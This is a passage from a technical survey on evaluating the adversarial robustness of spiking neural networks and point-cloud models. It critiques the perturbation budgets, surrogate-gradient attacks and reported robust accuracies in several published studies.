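Yu and colleagues also trained VGGSNN on gesture recordings altered by their attack, and reported the robust accuracy of the resulting networks. Combining the success rates above with clean accuracy gives robust accuracy for the ordinary networks. The table compares the ordinary networks with those trained against B1 = 8,000.

| Test budget | Binary grid: ordinary, trained | Integer grid: ordinary, trained |
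|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1%, 48.3% | 94.8%, 68.8% |
| B1 = 2,000 | 44.4%, 18.1% | 80.9%, 64.6% |
| B1 = 4,000 | 9.7%, 9.4% | 64.6%, 61.8% |
| B1 = 8,000 | 1.4%, 6.3% | 42.7%, 54.5% |
| B0 = 1,000 | 42.0%, 27.8% | 74.3%, 68.4% |
| B0 = 4,000 | 1.0%, 6.3% | 30.9%, 55.6% |
| B∞ = 1 | 3.5%, 9.4% | 32.3%, 40.6% |

Training on binary grids reduced clean accuracy by almost half, with little benefit. The trained network did much worse than the ordinary network at the smaller budgets and no better than chance (about 9% for the dataset's 11 gestures) at the larger ones.

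On integer grids, training raised robust accuracy by about 12 percentage points at a budget of B1 = 8,000. At B1 = 2,000, robust accuracy fell by 16 points because the trained network misclassified so many unaltered recordings. Whether the training was worthwhile therefore depends on which budget the tester considers realistic.

Attack success rates make the training look better, because they leave out the recordings that a network already gets wrong. Over the nine retiming tests on integer grids, the average success rate was 51% against the ordinary network and 20% against the one trained at B1 = 8,000. Networks trained against changed values instead of shifted spikes had averages of 31% to 37%. (The paper states that success rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy, but its figures correctly take clean accuracy into account.)

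Clean accuracy differed with other training budgets. Training against B∞ = 1 left it at 22.9% on binary grids and 52.1% on integer grids, while training against B0 = 4,000 left it at 22.6% and 72.2%. Training on the average of the losses from all three budgets gave 37.5% clean accuracy on integer grids and did not reduce the attacks' average success rate below that from training against B1 alone.

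The integer network trained at B1 = 8,000 had a robust accuracy of 40.6% at B∞ = 1 and 43.4% at B∞ = 3. True robust accuracy can't rise when the budget grows, so the search must have missed some attacks at B∞ = 3, where the true figure is at most 40.6%.

Yu and colleagues also tried filters on binary gesture recordings and concluded that simple filtering can't stop the attack without severely reducing clean accuracy. In most of these tests, they applied a filter only some of the time. When they smoothed every recording over time, clean accuracy fell to 56.3% and the attack at B1 = 8,000 succeeded 38.2% of the time, so robust accuracy was about 35%. Adversarial training at that budget had reached only 6.3% on binary grids. However, they don't say whether the attack accounted for the filter, and one designed to do so might succeed more often.

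### The same budget with finer time bins

B∞ and B1 are measured in bins, so the shifts they allow depend on the length of a bin. Yu and colleagues repeated the attack on VGGSNN with gesture recordings divided into more bins.

| Time bins | Binary: B1 = 8,000 | Binary: B0 = 4,000 | Integer: B∞ = 3 | Integer: B1 = 16,000 | Integer: B0 = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 85.0% | 79.1% | 95.9% |
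| 20 | 90.6% | 48.0% | 97.4% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 49.2% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| 40 | 29.1% | 13.3% | 95.0% | 57.8% | 81.7% |

With 40 bins instead of 10, each bin is a quarter as long, so a total shift of 8,000 bins covers a quarter as much time. Events that used to share a cell also spread over several, so 4,000 moves affect a smaller share of the occupied cells. Both changes make the same numerical budget tighter, which probably explains much of the drop on binary grids.

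B∞ behaves differently. With a limit of three bins, the attack on integer grids succeeded more often when the recording was divided into 40 bins than into 10, even though three bins cover only 7.5% of the recording instead of 30%. Each spike moves a shorter distance, but every occupied cell has its own allowance, and the finer grid has more occupied cells.

### Is one bin within the timing error of a camera?

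Yu and colleagues call retiming realistic because event cameras have delays and timestamp jitter (random variation in recorded times). They argue that the attack stays within this timing uncertainty, but they give their budgets in bins and don't convert them to milliseconds.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos, whose attack the previous section described, used 300-millisecond N-MNIST recordings and 1.45-second gesture recordings. Splitting recordings of those lengths into ten equal bins gives bins of 30 milliseconds for N-MNIST and 145 milliseconds for gestures. With the same split, a CIFAR10-DVS bin could be as short as 2 milliseconds only if the whole recording lasted 20 milliseconds.

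Documented camera delays are much shorter. For a 640 × 480 model, the camera maker iniVation (2025) lists a typical latency of under 1 millisecond between a change in brightness and the event, and a timestamp unit of 200 microseconds. Pixel noise and the way the camera assigns timestamps also limit their precision, so the unit alone doesn't show how accurate they are (iniVation, 2020). In laboratory tests of a commercial camera, Sengupta (2025), in *Demystifying Event-Based Camera Latency*, found that worst-case latency can exceed 1 to 2 milliseconds and that the camera's settings can increase average latency and jitter tenfold.

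No single latency figure covers every camera. Chassagnol, Blattner and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Latency Measurements of Event Cameras*, measured three models and stress that the hardware configuration and procedure must be specified precisely. Even so, one bin is 15 times as long as a 2-millisecond delay on N-MNIST and more than 70 times as long on gestures. Comparing the bin with latency also favours the claim, because a delay that affects all events equally doesn't change their order or spacing.

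Small timing errors can still move some spikes to another bin. An event 1 millisecond before the end of a bin lands in the next one if it arrives 2 milliseconds late. If events are spread evenly over time, a 2-millisecond delay would move about 7% of them into the next bin on N-MNIST and 1.4% on gestures. B∞ = 1 allows far more change, since every spike can move to a neighbouring bin in either direction.

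The smallest B1 budget on gestures is closer in scale. A total shift of 2,000 bins can move at most 1.2% of the spikes, and the attack succeeded on 52.6% to 64.4% of recordings, depending on the network. But the attacker could pick any spikes, and a grid doesn't record which events were near the edge of a bin, so these results don't establish that timing errors of a millisecond or two can fool the networks. To test that, an attack would have to shift the original timestamps by that amount and then sort the events into bins.

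### What the "matched" comparison with flips matched

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues compare retiming with two attacks that flip cells, SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack of Lun and colleagues. They set the same number as the limit for all three and call the budgets matched, but the limit is on moved spikes for retiming and on changed cells for the other two. Yu and colleagues note elsewhere that one move changes up to two cells, so at a limit of 4,000, retiming can change up to 8,000 cells and SpikeFool can change 4,000.

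Halving the number of moves makes the comparison with flip attacks fairer, because moving a spike can change two cells. In the table, the flip attacks can change up to 400 cells on N-MNIST and 4,000 on the other datasets. The first column of results is for retiming with the same number of moves, as in the paper. The second is for retiming with half as many, so that it can change no more cells than the flip attacks. All the grids are binary.

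| Dataset and network | Retiming, same number | Retiming, half the number | SpikeFool | Sparse dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ConvNet | 98.5% | 13.0% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 100% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 99.8% | 18.3% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 98.5% | 67.9% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 98.9% | 87.2% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
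| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 80% | 42% | 93% | 100% |

With the same number, retiming has the highest success rate in four of the six rows. With the same limit on changed cells, it leads only for VGGSNN on gestures, by 2.2 percentage points. That lead is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists a 100% success rate for the sparse dynamic attack with the same network, dataset and limit.

The integer results change in the same way. On N-MNIST with ResNet18, retiming succeeded 86.1% of the time with 200 moves. The sparse dynamic attack succeeded 48.3% of the time with 200 changed cells and 97.3% with 400.

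On a binary grid, a flip attack can reproduce any retiming of k spikes with at most 2k flips. The best attack with up to 2k flips is therefore at least as strong as the best retiming attack with k moves. When retiming still beats SpikeFool after the correction, SpikeFool's search must have missed successful changes that its budget allowed.

According to the appendix, retiming also succeeds under limits on each spike's shift and on the total shift. But the success rates it lists for binary grids are the same as the main results for B0 alone. Those tests limited only the number of moves, so a spike could travel up to nine bins.

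## What can justify the size of a budget?

Researchers can defend the size of a budget by arguing that people wouldn't notice the change, that the true label stays the same, that the change is within the sensor's error, that an attacker could produce it physically, or that earlier papers used the same size. A size that meets one of these criteria may fail another. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) describes older attacks that place an object on a car's roof. Anyone could see the object, but the correct label is still "car". An attack that moves thousands of points by a few millimetres each may be invisible, but it may be impossible to build an object that a scanner records in exactly that way.

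### From a unit sphere to centimetres

Most of these grounds depend on physical size, which scaling removes. If a program fits an object into a sphere of radius one by dividing all its distances by R, a budget of ε lets a point of the real object move by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{physical}}=\varepsilon\times R .$$

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard box for a car that is 4.6 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.6 high. Half its length is 2.3 metres, and a sphere that encloses its corners has a radius of 2.6 metres. A perturbation radius of 0.05 is therefore 11.5 to 13 centimetres on the car, and 3 centimetres on a chair that fits in a sphere of radius 0.6 metres. The table uses the 2.6-metre sphere for the car and a sphere around the same paper's 1.7-metre-high box for the person.

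| Radius in the unit sphere | Car (R = 2.6 m) | Person (R = 0.95 m) | Chair (R = 0.6 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 cm | 5 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.18 | 47 cm | 17 cm | 11 cm |
| 0.45 | 117 cm | 43 cm | 27 cm |

Tests on driving data usually state the budget in centimetres, which creates the opposite problem. A shift of 10 centimetres is 0.04 of the car's radius but 0.11 of the person's, so the same budget distorts the person nearly three times as much relative to size. A fixed fraction suits a limit on how much a shape may change, while a fixed distance suits a limit based on a sensor or a manufacturing process.

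### Would people notice?

In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue that people notice small changes more easily in point clouds than in images. A photograph's own patterns hide faint noise. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, and a point that leaves the surface looks like a spike.

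Other papers agree that the size of a movement is only part of what makes it visible. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on cleaning up attacked clouds, notes that early attacks adapted from image attacks left conspicuous points detached from the surface. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) attributes visible changes to points leaving the surface. *Hide in Thicket* (2024) starts from the intuition that people are more sensitive to changes in some parts of an object than in others. If so, no single radius can mark the limit of what people notice. A point moved 0.05 above a flat table top would probably stand out more than one moved the same distance among the leaves of a plant.

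To make changes less visible, *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) instead caps each point's movement at the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud. For 1,024 points spread evenly over a unit sphere, the cap is about 0.11, or 29 centimetres at the scale of the car. For 2,048 points, it is about 0.08. The cap adapts to the sampling density, but this doesn't establish that people would miss a change of that size.

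Tests with human observers appear to be scarce. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, call their attack "very imperceptible to humans" based on pictures of the altered clouds. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), twenty participants scored a random mix of clean and altered clouds, and the clouds with an added ball of points were the most noticeable. However, that paper is about backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model later responds to a trigger. The scores compare types of trigger and don't give a radius at which people begin to notice. Wen and colleagues collected preferences from paid workers on the site Amazon Mechanical Turk, which can be used to rank attacks but not to set a threshold.

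To find the radius at which people notice a perturbation, a researcher could show them an original cloud and an altered one and ask which is altered. People who can't tell will be right half the time, so repeating the test at several radii would show where they start to do better than chance, for a given number of points and display method. Asking people to name the object would show where they stop recognising it, which could be at a much larger radius.

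Even a well-measured threshold for what people notice in a point cloud may not matter in practice. A self-driving car's detector reads the laser scanner's output directly, and nobody inspects the cloud first. An attacker who alters the data risks being caught by automatic checks, while one who alters an object risks being noticed by people who see the object itself, with its colour and shading.

### Is the label still correct?

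Even if nobody cares whether a change is visible, a budget is too large if it lets the attacker turn one object into another.

A chair might have its seat at 45 centimetres and the top of its backrest at 85. An attacker who moves the seat up by 20 centimetres and the top of the backrest down by 20 brings both to 65, which turns the chair into a tall stool. With R = 0.6 metres, this takes a radius of 0.33. The budget of 0.45 that Hamdi and colleagues used allows this change, but a budget of 0.18 doesn't. An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification may never make this one, but anyone who claims that every perturbation within the budget preserves the label has to account for it.

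The best evidence that a budget preserves the true class would come from asking people to classify shapes altered as far as the budget allows, including shapes deliberately altered to resemble another class. Pictures of typical attacks are weaker evidence, because most attacks aren't designed to change the true class. Some limits don't need this test. For example, one attack by Liu, Yu and Su keeps each point within the small triangle of the surface that it came from, which changes how densely the points cover the surface but not the surface itself.

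In object detection, the correct answer also includes a box around each object, and moving the points can move the correct box. Lehner and colleagues count a car as detected only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by more than 0.7, where overlap is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose an attack lifts every point of a 1.6-metre-high car by 30 centimetres. A detector that follows the points perfectly would place its box 30 centimetres higher, and the overlap with the original box would be 1.3/1.9, or 0.68, so the test would count the car as missed. With a lift of 10 centimetres, the overlap would be 0.88, and the car would still count as detected.

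### Driving data and sensor error

Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked eight detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans. They tested six caps on the straight-line distance each point could move, from 0.5 to 10 centimetres. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, and report the share of its score on unaltered scans that each detector kept under attack.

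At 10 centimetres, the detectors kept an average of 47.3% of their clean scores on KITTI, a set of road scans from Germany. Voxel-RCNN kept 80.2% and PointPillar kept 7.3%. At the smaller sizes most detectors kept similar shares, so a test at 1 centimetre would not have shown most of the difference between them at 10 centimetres.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) tested SECOND, one of the eight detectors, with the same six sizes on five minutes of simulated driving.

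| Largest movement of a point | SECOND on KITTI, share of clean score kept | SECOND in simulation, share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 99.58% | 99.85% |
| 1 cm | 97.67% | 98.77% |
| 3 cm | 95.12% | 93.28% |
| 5 cm | 91.95% | 89.07% |
| 7 cm | 85.74% | 82.79% |
| 10 cm | 70.80% | 73.20% |

The KITTI figures understate how much damage these budgets allow. SECOND sorts points into small boxes, 5 centimetres wide in this test, and averages the points in each. When the attack pushes points into other boxes, the gradient it followed no longer applies. At 7 centimetres the standard attack slightly raised SECOND's score, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan got the results in the table by moving every point in the opposite direction. Changes designed against another detector, PointRCNN, worked better and left SECOND with 49.8% of its clean score at 10 centimetres, while changes designed against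 a model that labels individual points left it with 48.1%.

A budget in centimetres doesn't make tests on different sensors equally hard either. With a budget of 10 centimetres, the detector PDV kept 61.6% of its score on the KITTI dataset and 84.4% on Waymo, a difference that Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute to Waymo's denser scans.

They give two reasons for the sizes of their budgets. They stop at 10 centimetres because larger movements deform objects unrealistically, which they illustrate with pictures of a car. They also say that similar perturbations could plausibly occur without an attacker, because scanners make errors in distance and angle, weather scatters the beams, and the vehicle's motion distorts the scan. The second reason explains why errors occur but doesn't show that they reach 10 centimetres.

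To support that size, a tester would need the scanner's documented range error at the relevant distances. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, an error above 10 centimetres would occur about once in 1.7 million readings, or in roughly one scan out of 18 if each scan has 100,000 points. An attack with a 10-centimetre budget, however, can move every point that far.

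The same study simulates ordinary sensor noise and vehicle shaking by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.06 to each coordinate (6 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres). With noise that large, about 43% of points would move more than 10 centimetres. So 10 centimetres is either an extreme error or a typical one, depending on which figure describes the scanner. The simulated figure was assumed for the test rather than measured on a particular sensor.

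Even a documented sensor error would justify only how far each point moves. Random errors move points in unrelated directions, while an attacker chooses every direction to do the most harm. If an attack needs 1,000 points to move towards or away from the scanner in a particular pattern, independent errors have a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching it. Random errors are therefore the right way to test how well a detector handles sensor error. An attack within the same range tests how bad the worst pattern could be.

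### A 30-centimetre budget for unusual cars

Lehner and colleagues use a larger limit, 30 centimetres, for a different purpose. They deform cars in the training data so that models will recognise damaged or unusual cars. They move points only along the line from the scanner, because a scanner measures distance along its beam. A point can plausibly appear nearer or further, but a sideways shift would put it where no beam went. They also move neighbouring points together, which keeps the surface smooth.

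The same 30-centimetre setting was applied to two older attacks, one of which uses Chamfer distance. If that setting capped only an average distance, one point in a hundred could move 30 metres while the rest stayed still.

The attacks did very different amounts of damage at 30 centimetres. A model that labels each point of a scan had an overlap score of 96.0% for cars on clean data. It fell to 62.6% under the smooth deformations, 17.1% under the Chamfer attack and 11.2% under an ℓ2 attack. (The older attacks also had the advantage of fitting their changes to each test scan.)

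Training on altered shapes is an indirect way to check whether they resemble real ones. If they do, the model should get better at recognising real cars it hasn't seen. Lehner and colleagues trained on German scans and tested on American ones. The overlap score for cars rose from 72.1% to 82.4% with their deformations, but fell to 35.5% with the Chamfer attack's and 24.5% with the ℓ2 attack's. These results support treating the smooth, beam-aligned changes as realistic variation between cars, but they don't support 30 centimetres as a general limit, since the other attacks used the same number.

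### What printing an object adds

A digital attacker chooses the position of every point the model receives, while someone who builds an object controls only its surface. The scanner and the sampling program determine which points the model receives from that surface.

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, measured how this loss of control affects an attack's success. They limited each point's movement to 0.1, discouraged gaps between neighbouring points and blocked movements into the object, where a scanner can't see. They then rebuilt a closed surface from the altered points and sampled new points from it. The table shows how often the attack made PointNet++ give any wrong answer.

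| Object | Altered points | New points, chosen close to the altered ones | New points, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Bottle | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Car | 100% | 95.3% | 18.1% |
| Chair | 99.7% | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Monitor | 100% | 79.7% | 15.6% |
| Sofa | 100% | 99.4% | 26.9% |

Random sampling weakened the attack far more than rebuilding the surface did. For cars, most of the digital success depended on the exact positions of the points. Tsai and colleagues also printed and scanned ten altered objects, and seven still fooled the model, though ten objects are too few to estimate a success rate. The failures were mostly complex objects, for which the scanner lost many points.

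Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, alter the surface directly, so they don't have to rebuild it. Their attack penalises changes in curvature because, they argue, simple distances don't capture whether a shape looks natural. In simulation, it made PointNet give a chosen wrong answer 98.5% of the time. The attacks of Tsai and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, which start from points, succeeded 14.8% and 19.7% of the time once turned into surfaces.

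The success rate of the surface attack fell to 82.5% when it also had to survive rotation, and the average Chamfer distance rose from 0.0031 to 0.0074. An attack that must work from many angles thus needed a larger change and still succeeded less often. Printing and scanning 50 of these objects lowered success only a little further, to 80.1%. (This must be an average over several scans or samples, since a plain count of 50 objects can give only multiples of 2%.)

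These tests support the claim that an attacker could make such objects, at least for a desktop 3D scanner. Neither study tried them on a vehicle's laser scanner. Physical feasibility doesn't limit the size of a change, because a printer can make a large bump as easily as a small one. A tester who relies on feasibility can require a printable surface and random resampling, but needs another criterion, such as whether the object keeps its true label, to decide how large the change may be.

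### Does keeping the spike count hide an attack?

Retiming spikes keeps each pixel's spike count, and therefore its average firing rate over the recording, but other statistics can reveal the change. Suppose a gesture recording has 163,000 spikes spread evenly over ten time bins, or 16,300 per bin. If an attack moves 2,000 spikes from one bin to the next, the first bin loses 12% of its spikes and the second gains 12%. An attack could avoid changing the bin totals by moving equal numbers of spikes in both directions. But a moving edge makes neighbouring pixels respond at nearly the same time, so a detector could also look for spikes whose timing no longer matches that of neighbouring pixels.

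An attack may also not need to keep the exact spike count to evade a check on the total. In Büchel and colleagues' chip experiments, SpikeFool's successful attacks raised the number of spikes by a median of 9.3%. If spike counts in ordinary recordings of the same gesture differ by more than that, the check would miss many of these attacks too.

We therefore need to measure whether preserving counts makes an attack harder to detect in general. A fair experiment would train a detector on clean and altered recordings and compare attacks that preserve the count with attacks that don't, at the same number of changed cells. Yu and colleagues tried filters against retiming, but their results don't answer this question because a filter alters a recording without classifying it as clean or tampered with.

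### Sizes taken from earlier papers

Reusing a budget from an earlier study makes results easier to compare. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues used the same six budgets for moving points as the KITTI study, so a reader can see that SECOND's performance declined similarly on real and simulated scans. Their other budgets match less well. They added 300 points, while the earlier study added 164 on KITTI, and they removed at most 1.5% of the points, while the earlier study removed up to 2%.

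But borrowing a size from an earlier paper supports a claim of realism only if the size was originally chosen to be realistic. Hamdi and colleagues didn't choose 0.18 and 0.45 for that reason. Later papers that use these radii can compare their attacks with AdvPC, but they need new evidence to claim that the changes are hard to see, preserve the label or could happen outside a computer.

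## Does surviving an attack within the budget show that a model is robust?

When an attack fails, either the model is robust to every change the budget allows, or the search missed one that works. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget, and a better search can only lower the bound.

The bound can be very loose. Section 4 described a CIFAR-10 network that *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports as adversarially trained at 2/255. In that paper's tests at 8/255, the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded on 28.23% of images, which gives a robust accuracy of 65.1%. Changing only how the attack estimates gradients raised the success rate to 62.16% and lowered robust accuracy to 34.3%.

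### Sharp and flat surrogate gradients

Because a spiking neuron's output has no useful derivative, the attacker runs the network unchanged but uses a surrogate gradient to calculate how changes to the pixels would affect the loss. One of the simplest is a rectangle of width w around the threshold:

$$g(x)=\frac1w\ \text{ if } |x|<\frac w2,\ \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where x is the neuron's potential minus its threshold.

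If a neuron's potential is 0.4 below the threshold and the surrogate has a width of 0.5, the surrogate is zero and no gradient passes through the neuron. Backpropagation multiplies these values across layers, so a narrow surrogate can remove most of the gradient before it reaches the pixels. With a width of 2, the surrogate is 0.5 and the gradient passes through. But a neuron 0.9 below the threshold also gets 0.5, even though a small change to the image may be unable to make it fire. A wide surrogate can therefore steer the attack in the wrong direction.

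Lun and colleagues attacked one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with six surrogates. The network's clean accuracy was 94.72%.

| Attacker's surrogate | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.20% | 69.0% |
| Triangle | 41.29% | 55.6% |
| Rectangle, width 1 (used in training) | 52.36% | 45.1% |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 64.13% | 34.0% |
| Arctangent | 68.56% | 29.8% |
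| Lun and colleagues' own | 79.56% | 19.4% |

Their own surrogate is a bell curve that is wider and flatter where the neurons' potentials vary more. The surrogate used in training ranked only fourth, so it is a poor default for an attacker.

Much of the spread in the table arises because these attacks took a single step of the full radius. When the researchers ran PGD on the same network at the same radius, its success rate ranged from 92.47% to 100% across four ways of estimating gradients. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore zero or very close to it, so even the lowest figure in the table is about 19 percentage points too high.

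### Trying many surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work can try several. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) ran each attack with 16 surrogate settings and three other gradient approximations, and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. This combined attack is at least as strong as the best single run, and usually stronger, because different surrogates succeed on different images.

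They tested it on the published models of SNN-RAT, a training method that was then the strongest defence for spiking networks. The original evaluation had used seven-step PGD with the surrogate gradient used in training. All the results below are robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 69.32% |
| 7-step PGD, training surrogate | 21.16% | 11.31% |
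| 7-step PGD, all approximations | 13.47% | 7.76% |
| 20-step PGD, all approximations | 10.06% | 6.04% |
| 40-step PGD, all approximations | 9.45% | 5.84% |
| Auto-PGD, all approximations | 9.07% | 5.22% |
| Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, all approximations | 7.69% | 4.72% |

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Better gradients account for more than half of the total drop in robust accuracy on both datasets, and a better search accounts for the rest. The models' robust accuracy at this radius was at most about two fifths of the originally published figures.

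Özdenizci and Legenstein also checked their own models for misleading gradients. They generated adversarial images using a different model and tested them on the target. If these images worked better than a direct attack with full access to the target, the direct attack's gradients would be suspect. For one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the direct attack left 13.18% robust accuracy, while images generated using two other models left 29.81% and 42.27%. The direct attack passed this check, but that doesn't establish that it found every failure.

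### A surrogate for each neuron

The ensemble used fixed shapes for the whole network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, instead give every neuron its own surrogate at every time step and adjust it as the attack proceeds. Their starting point is the arctangent surrogate

$$g(x)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x)^2\right]},$$

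where a larger α makes the curve sharper. The area under the whole curve is 1. They measure vanishing by the share of this area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does:

$$G(x)=\int_{-|x|}^{|x|}g(t)\,dt=\frac2\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac\pi2\,\alpha|x|\Big).$$

A G near 1 means that the neuron sits far out on the curve's tail, where hardly any gradient passes. The method chooses the sharpest curve that keeps the average of G at or below a set level A. Because G rises more and more slowly with distance, its average can't exceed its value at the average distance. The attack therefore only has to track how far each neuron usually is from its threshold:

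$$\alpha=\frac{2}{\pi\,(M+1.5D)}\tan\!\Big(\frac{\pi A}{2}\Big).$$

M is a running average of the neuron's distance from the threshold, and D is a running average of how much that distance varies. With A = 0.85 and no variation, a neuron that stays about 0.5 from its threshold gets an α of 5.3, and one that stays about 0.05 away gets 53. Neurons that a tiny change might flip therefore get a sharp, accurate surrogate, while distant ones get a flat surrogate that still passes some gradient.

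The second part of the attack, SA-PGD, changes how each step is computed. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves as far at each step as one with a consistent gradient. SA-PGD accumulates gradients over successive steps, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. It also scales each pixel's step according to the recent size of that pixel's gradients, caps the step, and brings the image back within the radius. A version without the cap started faster but fell behind APGD as the number of steps grew.

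### Robust accuracy under the old and new attacks

Wang and colleagues trained their own networks with four existing defences and tested them only at the ℓ∞ radius used in training, 8/255. The defences are plain adversarial training, two versions of it that add a penalty (RAT on the weights, SR on the gradients), and TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stable predictions.

The paper reports attack success rates without defining the denominator. On CIFAR10-DVS, every success rate and clean accuracy is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests that each is a percentage of the same 1,000 test recordings. The robust accuracies below are therefore 100% minus the success rate. "Best earlier" means APGD with whichever of five older gradient estimates worked best.

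| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | APGD, best earlier | APGD, adaptive surrogate | SA-PGD, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 78.7% | 22.8% | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.0% | 26.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SR | 77.9% | 34.2% | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 29.4% | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 51.9% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100, RAT | 55.4% | 15.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |
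| CIFAR-100, SR | 52.1% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, plain | 79.7% | 63.9% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, RAT | 82.5% | 64.8% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, SR | 79.4% | 63.7% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.6% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 63.2% |

If the success rates covered only correctly classified inputs, the robust accuracy figures would be lower, but the gap would remain. For plain training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy would fall from 17.9% to 9.1% instead of from 22.8% to 11.6%.

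A stronger attack can also change which defence looks best. On CIFAR10-DVS, the four defences are within about 2 percentage points of each other under the older attacks, but TRADES leads plain training by 12 points under the new one. On CIFAR-100, RAT drops from first place to third, though the differences are small.

The attack's two parts, SA-PGD and the adaptive surrogate, depend on each other. With the surrogate from training, SA-PGD barely changed the success rate on the plain CIFAR-10 network (75.38% to 75.11%). With the adaptive surrogate, it raised the rate from 84.06% to 88.44%. Much of the adaptive surrogate's advantage comes from choosing a good sharpness, since a single fixed α tuned for the attack reached 84.04% with SA-PGD.

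### Are spiking networks "significantly overestimated"?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the robustness of current spiking networks "has been significantly overestimated". The evidence is strong for CIFAR-10, where the new attack removed 30% to 50% of the robust accuracy that the best earlier attack had left. Each additional success is a misclassified image within the same radius. The comparison also favors earlier evaluations, since according to the paper, earlier work on gradient estimates compared attacks using only ten steps of PGD.

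The clearest case involves parallel spiking neurons, which do not reset after a spike. On CIFAR-10, the SA-PGD attack succeeded 43.43% of the time with HART, a gradient estimate derived for another type of neuron, compared with 78.62% with the surrogate gradient from training and 98.56% with the adaptive surrogate. A tester who relied on HART would have reported a robust accuracy of about 57% when the true figure was below 2%.

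The overestimate varies a lot, however. It was 13 percentage points for RAT on CIFAR-10 but under 3 for SR on CIFAR-100 and for TRADES on CIFAR10-DVS. Interpreting results on event recordings such as CIFAR10-DVS also requires caution, because the number of events that 8/255 represents depends on how the counts are scaled.

The new attack isn't always the strongest, either. With Poisson coding on CIFAR-10, HART succeeded 63.60% of the time and the adaptive surrogate 62.84%. The paper reports its own method's results at the best of several values of A, while two of the older methods were run with their original settings. This gives the adaptive surrogate some advantage in a ranking of attacks, but it doesn't weaken the upper bounds, because a successful attack counts however many settings the attacker tried.

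Wang and colleagues trained their own networks, so their results alone don't establish that the robustness of particular published models was overestimated. The SNN-RAT results show this for two published models at the same radius. Together, the two papers support the claim of overestimated robustness for adversarially trained image classifiers under ℓ∞ budgets. Neither paper tests attacks that flip or retime spikes. In those attacks, the attacker searches over whole spikes, and gradients may fail in other ways.

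The new figures are also upper bounds on robustness, because the attack's success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps. *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing work typically uses attacks based on time-averaged gradients, which leaves open how much attacking individual time steps would raise the success rate.

A comparison with a conventional network gives another reason to doubt that spikes alone provide much protection. Özdenizci and Legenstein trained a conventional VGG11 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which kept 45.05% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for image models. The most robust of Wang and colleagues' spiking networks on that dataset, which used Poisson coding, kept at most 36.4%. The architectures and training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to spikes alone.

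### Adaptive attacks on point cloud defences

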